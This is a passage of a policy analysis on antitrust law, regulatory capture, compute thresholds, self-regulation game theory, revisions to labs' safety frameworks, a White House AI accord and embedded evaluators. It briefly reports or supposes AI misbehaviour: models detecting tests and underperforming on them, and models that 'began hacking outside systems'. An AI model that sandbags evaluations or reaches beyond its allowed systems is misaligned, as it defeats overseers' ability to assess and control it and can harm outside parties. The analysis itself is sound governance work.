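The evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation is weaker than this argument suggests. Much of it comes from the companies themselves, which would benefit from an exemption even if the law had never stopped them from doing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members share threat reports without one. OpenAI also said in September that it saw no need to wait. But *Buist* came six days after Amodei's essay, and even if the case fails, lawyers who warned companies not to talk publicly about slowing down will feel vindicated.

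Legal uncertainty therefore seems a poor excuse for refusing to share threat reports or to test models together, though a review letter or new guidelines would make both easier. It is a much better reason for avoiding a binding pause, because the legal risk there is real and neither a letter nor guidelines would remove it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that several senators tried to address this risk through the annual defence bill. If lawmakers take that route, a joint pause without public rules would still leave the companies to decide when it begins, whom it binds and when it ends.

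## Judging safety rules that developers ask governments to adopt

Developers that fear the antitrust risk of a joint pause can ask the government to require one. US law protects the request almost completely, even if the companies make it together and hope it will hurt their competitors.

### Why asking for a rule is usually lawful

Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, from 1961, railroads had run a publicity campaign against trucking companies, and Pennsylvania's governor had vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The lower courts ruled against the railroads for trying to destroy competition from trucks, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Justice Hugo Black wrote that it is "neither unusual nor illegal" to seek laws in the hope of gaining an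 advantage over competitors.

The second case, from 1965, is closer to the AI dispute. A miners' union and several large coal companies had allegedly persuaded the US labour secretary to set a minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power agency, which made it harder for small mines to compete. The Court held that joint efforts to influence officials don't violate antitrust law even if their purpose is to eliminate competition.

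The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in a later case, justifies the immunity on the grounds that elected officials need to hear what people want and that the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. A developer's hidden motive is therefore irrelevant in court. *Antitrust and Corruption* argues that the immunity now goes further than the Constitution requires and that Congress could narrow it, since the First Amendment has never protected false statements to government agencies.

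The immunity already has limits. In 1972 the Court considered a case against trucking companies accused of opposing their competitors' licence applications whether or not they had good grounds. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Justice William Douglas wrote that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not immune when an agency or court is deciding a case. A developer can tell Congress that all open-weight models are reckless, but it could be liable for giving a licensing agency false test results about a competitor's model.

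Companies also can't use a joint boycott to lobby the government. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against court-appointed defence lawyers in Washington who had together refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The lawyers could ask for more money, but they couldn't jointly stop work to get it. Similarly, AI developers can lobby for a mandatory pause, but they would probably not be immune from antitrust liability if they paused together to pressure Congress.

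### Steel conduit and plastic conduit

The immunity also doesn't extend to lobbying a private body whose standards governments copy. The US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed builders to run electrical wiring through steel tubes, called conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit and asked the association to approve it too. An expert panel agreed, leaving the final decision to the members at their 1980 annual meeting.

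Allied, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic. Allied alone paid the fees and expenses of 155 people, and the proposal lost by four votes. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but had subverted the process by packing the meeting.

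The trial judge threw out the verdict because he thought the association resembled a legislature. The Supreme Court sided with Indian Head by seven votes to two, because the association had no official authority, many of its members had a financial interest in restricting competition, and its rules did too little to prevent bias. The ruling covers only the harm that the standard did by itself, for example when private inspectors and insurers relied on it. Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, thought the decision created new uncertainties about the doctrine.

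The decision matters for AI because private bodies may write or apply the safety tests. Suppose the leading developers vote to adopt a test that open-weight models can't pass, and cloud companies then refuse to host any model that fails it. An excluded developer could sue over the vote, and the leading developers would not be immune just because they sincerely feared open-weight models. If Congress wrote the same test into law, the excluded developer would have no antitrust claim against the companies that had asked for it. Giving a standards body accurate evidence of a danger would not generally break antitrust law, according to the government's brief.

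### The capture argument, premise by premise

Opponents of a proposed law mainly argue that it is regulatory capture. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. The argument assumes that large firms shape the rule, that complying with it has fixed costs, that these costs burden small firms most, and that fewer firms therefore enter the market.

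The first premise is largely true. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 described advocacy as one. The interviews show what experts believed, and they predate much of the current lobbying. More recently, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and foreign rules up to June 2026 and found that the toughest US state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Complying with such laws costs the leading companies little because they already do what the laws require. But legislators may also have copied those practices because they knew that companies could follow them.

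The second premise is partly true. Anthropic's (2026) framework for federal legislation, published in June, would require a developer to write a safety framework, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Much of this costs about the same whatever the developer's revenue. Other costs rise with the developer's size, such as testing more models, protecting more data centres and paying penalties that scale with global revenue.

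Whether a rule's costs fall hardest on small firms depends on which firms it covers. The table shows the share of revenue that five developers would spend on compliance if it cost each of them $20 million a year. The largest earns slightly more than Anthropic's reported annualized revenue in August.

| Annual revenue | If the rule covers everyone | If firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
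| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | Nothing |
| $50 million | 40% | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm would probably close or stop building models that the rule covers. The exemption limits the cost of compliance to at most 4% of a firm's revenue, but it also penalises growth. If the firm earning $490 million grows to $510 million and keeps 60% of the extra sales as margin, it gains $12 million and then pays $20 million to comply. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties over two or three years.

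The fourth premise, that fewer firms enter, also depends on coverage. In the entry model described earlier, *n* + 1 is proportional to 1/√*F*, where *n* is the number of firms and *F* is the fixed cost. For frontier developers with fixed costs of $1 billion a year each, an extra $20 million raises *F* by 2% and lowers *n* + 1 by about 1%, which would shut out only a firm that was barely breaking even. For developers with fixed costs of $30 million, the same $20 million raises *F* by two thirds, enough to reduce a market of five firms to three.

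The capture argument is therefore strong against a rule that covers small developers but weak against one that covers only frontier developers. An independent evaluation might help a little-known developer win cautious customers, such as hospitals. A rule that keeps firms out may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

### Thresholds in California, Europe and Anthropic's proposal

Lawmakers usually identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, known as training compute. Some rules also consider the company's size.

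| | Training compute | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ | No minimum | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report incidents |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Above 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Independent evaluation, with ways to block or deter a dangerous model |

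In California, a smaller company that crosses the compute threshold still has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

A rule with only a compute threshold can cover surprisingly small companies. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A developer with $50 million in revenue could afford that, and our assumed compliance cost would exceed the cost of training the model. As chips improve, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute in the future, and suggests that a threshold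 based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

Size tests protect small firms but not heavily funded start-ups. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED noted that a handful might, since a competitive frontier model now requires billions of dollars in capital. Anthropic's proposal would cover a start-up with little revenue only if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so $20 million would add less than 2% to its spending.

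The better objection to a size test is that it leaves a gap in the protection that Anthropic says the public needs. A model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer earns $50 million, but Anthropic's thresholds would exempt that developer. Lawmakers could close the gap by testing small developers' most capable models at public expense.

### Amodei's testing proposal and Sacks's objections

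In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that publishing safety information was no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each covered model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

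Anthropic's accompanying framework offers several ways to limit the government's power. The agency might have to get a court order, or be allowed to act only on listed violations and not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could seek fast court review.

In August, after an investor criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei defended the company on X. He pointed to the size exemptions and wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing power. Sacks responded by calling any AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap in competition with China. He also argued that frontier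 AI is "too powerful to centralize".

Whether developers would have to queue for approval depends on which version of the rules lawmakers adopted. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency reviews published reports and evaluations, and acts if they are missing or inadequate or reveal a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers don't need a certificate before each release. Amodei's aircraft comparison suggests a stricter system. If every model needed a test before release, the wait could be long because, as Anthropic admits, a mature industry of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. A three-month wait would hurt a start-up with only one model more than a company already selling five.

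Sacks has a point about Chinese developers that never sell in the United States, since a US law would have little power over them. But the framework's thresholds make no exception for foreign companies, so a large Chinese developer that sells there could face the same duties as a US one. Kahn thought that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food regulation. Few restaurants would survive an inspection that cost 40% of their revenue, however, so his comparison fits a rule with Anthropic's thresholds better than a rule without them.

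King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a milder alternative, a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would give the government access to models but no power to stop a release. Developers would be free to ignore the resulting advice. The bill would harm competition less than Amodei's proposal, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model it knew was dangerous.

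### What testing would mean for open-weight developers

The *Washington Examiner* op-ed says that Amodei's plan would suppress open-source models, and notes that he told the Senate they were "going down a very dangerous path". Neither his June essay nor the duties in Anthropic's framework mention open weights. In August he said he favoured rules that left room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

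A rule that never mentions open weights can still be harder for open-weight models to meet. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could both help an amateur make a pathogen. The first keeps its model on its own servers behind a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. The second publishes its model's parameters, so anyone can remove the safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator judges the risk "as deployed" and takes active safeguards into account, so the closed model might pass while the open one fails.

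The difference in treatment may well be justified, because the open model is easier to misuse and a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A proposed remedy such as restricting access to the model after release would therefore achieve little, which is a reason to test open-weight models before release. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, which appears to cover publishing its parameters.

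Blocking the release of open-weight models could greatly reduce competition, because these models limit what closed developers can charge. A fair test would measure how much more a model helps users do harm than models they can already download. If equally dangerous open models are already available, blocking another one protects a closed competitor while adding little safety. Developers whose models fail should also be able to remove the dangerous ability, for instance by leaving certain biology data out of training, and retake the test.

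### Lobbying to weaken or block rules

Firms can capture a regulatory system without getting new rules added to it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals. A dominant firm may prefer weak or no regulation when a rule would cost it more than it would cost its smaller competitors.

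OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a US watchdog group. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These totals don't show what the companies asked for.

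Election spending gives a better idea of AI developers' aims. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz worked to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

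A company can support regulation in general and still weaken a particular bill. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause the developer, its users and the public.

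Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft would also override California's SB 53 and similar state laws. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market.

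*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, that the danger thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Anthropic has reason to fear abuse, since export controls had interrupted access to Fable 5 in June. But Mowshowitz concluded from that episode that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards.

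In August, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily meet, and two months later safety advocates accused it of seeking rules too weak to stop it. Either kind of rule could benefit Anthropic, so a legislator can't tell from its commercial interest alone which kind a given bill contains.

### Signs that a rule will exclude competitors

Companies know the technology and often supply draft legislation, which doesn't prove regulatory capture. Comparing the draft with the company's public statements reveals more. In its June framework, Anthropic warned against "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient reviewer, and suggested licences, ratings and random assignment to prevent it, but its draft bill let evaluators certify themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June proposal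 covered the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Legislators can ask opponents and small developers for competing drafts. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Exempting small firms from a safety rule usually helps competition, but exempting models already on sale usually helps the leading developers. Suppose a law requires a $20 million evaluation for every model released after January, and three large developers release theirs in December. A newcomer that releases an equally capable and no more dangerous model in March must pay $20 million that its competitors avoided. The same problem arises if the rule covers models sold to customers but exempts more powerful ones that a developer uses internally. Anthropic's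 framework does better on this point because its risk reports must cover substantially riskier internal models.

The evaluator that certifies a model should have no financial interest in any developer its decision might affect, including competitors of the one it tests. There also need to be enough evaluators. If only three firms are licensed to test models and the largest developers have booked them for the year, a small developer can't release its model, even if it can pay for the test and would pass. Public funding and a fair system for allocating evaluators would prevent this, and the government could do some of the testing itself.

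A safety rule should cost a developer with a harmless model much less than one whose model can carry out a serious cyberattack, even if both models crossed the same compute threshold. The government could start with a short screening test and require a full evaluation only for models that show a dangerous ability. If the screening test costs $200,000 and the full evaluation costs $20 million, a developer earning $50 million would spend 0.4% of its revenue on screening. Some models may detect a test and underperform on it, so the government would need to check a random sample of those that pass. A large developer that wants the full evaluation for everyone should have to show which dangers the cheaper test would miss.

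## Deciding how far to trust self-regulation

Few laws tell frontier developers how to keep their models safe, so most safeguards are self-regulation, meaning rules that firms write, apply and enforce on themselves, alone or jointly. How well firms follow these rules also matters for competition, because a company that wants people to accept a restriction, an antitrust exemption or a lenient bill usually also wants them to believe that it will keep its promises.

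### When a promise enforces itself

Game theory gives the conditions under which two rivals would keep a safety promise that nobody else enforces. Suppose each rival decides every round whether to keep its safeguards. If both keep them, each earns 3 a round, and if both drop them, each earns 2. If only one drops them, it earns 4 by releasing faster, and the other earns 1. As with the joint pause described earlier, both would drop their safeguards if there were only one round.

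Repetition gives each firm something to lose. Suppose each keeps its safeguards until it sees the other drop them, and then drops its own for good. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with this one, so that with δ = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Keeping the promise is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Breaking it is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it pays at least as well when

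δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

If dropping the safeguards could win the race outright, a developer that drops them alone might get a payoff of 7 instead of 4. The threshold would then rise to (7 − 3)/(7 − 2) = 0.8.

The weight a firm puts on the future, δ, also depends on how likely another round is. Suppose each round carries a one-in-four chance that one developer gets so far ahead that the others' reactions stop mattering to it. Then δ can't exceed 0.75, even for a perfectly patient firm. Firms would then keep the promise in an ordinary market but break it in a race for the larger prize. Faster AI research therefore weakens self-regulation both by enlarging the prize and by shortening the game.

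Slow detection also raises the minimum δ. If a firm can cheat for *k* rounds before its rival notices, it collects the high payoff *k* times, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5 with the ordinary payoff or δᵏ ≥ 0.8 with the winner's prize.

| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest δ, ordinary payoff of 4 | Lowest δ, winner's prize of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
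| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If a round is a month and δ is 0.9, the firm will keep its promise as long as a breach would be discovered within six months. With the winner's prize at stake, the breach would have to be discovered within two months.

### Whether fewer firms help

Most promises are easier to keep when there are few firms. Suppose *n* firms equally split a profit of 1 each round while they all keep their safeguards. The first firm to drop them takes the whole profit for one round, and then competition eliminates everyone's profit. If δ is the weight a firm gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, the promise holds when (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. The minimum δ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Firms can also watch each other more closely when there are few of them.

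When there are only a few firms, they can also more easily keep an understanding to neglect safety. The two-firm game assumed that dropping safeguards hurts the firms themselves, through accidents or lost customers. If the harm falls mostly on outsiders, both firms might earn 3.5 by dropping their safeguards, more than the 3 they get by keeping them. A firm would then break the understanding by improving its safeguards to attract cautious customers. The German carmakers had such an understanding when they avoided competing to clean diesel exhaust.

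Promises that depend on what rivals do can also fail together. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of abandoning a safeguard in a given year. If each promise lapses as soon as any rival's does, the chance that all four lapse is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Linking the promises may deter the first breach, because a developer has less to gain if it knows the others will follow. But deterrence would have to cut each developer's chance of breaking its promise first from 5% to about 1.3% for each safeguard to be as likely to survive as it was without the link.

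### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

The American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned the public against the industry. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt codes of good practice but didn't punish those that ignored them.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic releases that about 3,600 facilities had reported to the government, adjusted for each plant's size and industry, and found that members improved more slowly over time than non-members. King and Lenox thought that because the programme had no penalties, it had attracted firms that wanted its good name without the effort.

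Membership wasn't random, which complicates the comparison. The programme may also have raised standards among non-members, which would hide some of its benefit. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the non-random membership. They found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants, so at best the programme did little in those years.

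Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams of engineers, many on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and tells the assembled chief executives how their plants compare. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. The utilities accepted this because they believed another serious accident anywhere might close every plant in the country.

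Even so, INPO needed help from the state. Its inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, to little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company, and the company's top executives left. Rees had no control group, and the regulator itself became stricter after 1979, so we can't say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. But the Peach Bottom case shows fairly clearly that private inspectors could identify a plant's problems but couldn't always get the company to fix them without the regulator's help.

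### Conditions for success

The two industries differ in ways that the game would lead us to expect.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Somewhat | Severely | Somewhat |
| Do the firms compete for customers? | Yes | Hardly at all | Intensely |
| Do outsiders inspect each firm? | No | Regularly | At some firms, by consent |
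| What does a poor result cost? | Very little | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | Mostly reputation |
| Can a regulator step in? | Only under general pollution law | Yes, by closing the plant | Only in limited ways |

The second row is the most discouraging for AI. Most American utilities in INPO's early years had a local monopoly, so a plant that spent an extra month on repairs lost no customers to a neighboring utility, and the utilities could share embarrassing details freely. AI developers have much more to hide and much more to gain from a rival's delay.

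A credible penalty can make up for some of this. If a developer expects a penalty of 3 for dropping its safeguards, the winner's prize falls from 7 to 4, and the required weight on the future falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be 6 to have the same effect. Inspection and penalties can partly replace each other, but Responsible Care had neither.

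### The record on earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

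Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, though the company may just keep its security private. But outsiders can't tell that company from one that does nothing, and if a developer quietly weakened its security, no one would notice for a long time.

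The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five companies were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute has strong views on AI risk and chose the indicators, so the ranking of companies is probably more reliable than the absolute grades.

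### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Developers make their most important promises in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it wanted to focus on the most severe risks and be clearer about what counted as enough protection. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

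Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, eight days before it first declared that the standard applied to one of its models. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. The new standard may have been more realistic, because insiders like these are very hard to stop, but a company gets little credit for meeting a standard it lowered a week earlier.

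The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced a fixed trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy with more flexible responses. Under the original policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. A board member preferred the new approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That comparison supports the critics more than the company, since Ulysses asked his sailors to tie him up because he knew he would later want to get free.

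The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely at the highest threshold, which Anthropic would reach if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automated research had plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that every developer at that point show that even thieves backed by a major state couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also be able to stop their own chief executives from getting round the rules on using those models. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central logs of its critical development work, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports that an outsider has reviewed.

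Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

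Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace.

This argument about risk is reasonable, but any developer can make it about its competitors, and Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the original promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust because the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, recalled that none of the Anthropic employees they had talked to about the earlier policy had said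 it depended on other companies adopting something similar.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which was also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a good reply to part of this. It argues that if people punish every revision, companies will keep policies that don't work and avoid admitting mistakes, so critics should judge each change on its merits. GovAI, an AI governance research group, reaches a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers preferred honesty about constraints to promises that the company wouldn't keep. They liked the new risk reports and safety roadmap, though both rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

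Anthropic published four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, about one every five weeks. Some of the revisions may be minor, but anyone relying on a promise in the policy has to check that the current version still contains it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A conditional promise can be at least as good as an unconditional one. In the repeated game, the firms cooperate only because each threatens to stop if the other does. A developer that kept its safeguards whatever its rivals did would give them no reason to keep theirs. Anthropic has a set of conditional commitments. It aims to follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

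But outsiders have to be able to check the condition. OpenAI's clause is fairly easy to check, because outsiders can see a rival's release and OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model is harder to check, because it depends on the company's own belief that it has a significant lead, and outsiders can't measure a lead over models that other companies haven't released.

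The clause also lifts the promise when it would matter most, in a close race, where developers are most tempted to cut corners. A developer with a comfortable lead gives up little by promising to wait. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thought it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That is hard to prove, but requiring every developer to keep the same promise is the obvious way to make a conditional promise safe.

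### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government chose a voluntary approach instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

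1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

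A story published the same day showed why the fourth layer might matter. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A direct route to independent directors is useful because an internal team can find a problem and still fail to persuade executives.

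The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that legislation may eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims if they discussed release dates or limits on output.

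Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found an important gap in the accord, which doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls and ask it to examine only the safest part of the system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but anyone can see that the gap exists. She also warns that very expensive assessments would shut out smaller developers.

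Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force began planning a system for developers to report incidents and warned that it wouldn't tolerate late notification, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

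Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies accepted dates for their commitments in early December.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
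| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

Dates make the accord much easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is. But the last item commits a company only to aim for a meeting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline without learning whether its controls work.

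### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord requires. In his September essay, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. Their job is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection delay from months to days.

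Anthropic chose the evaluators itself. The first was the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the arrangement. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Anthropic is paying for the work directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

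METR followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received Anthropic equipment and workspace. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with several others. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

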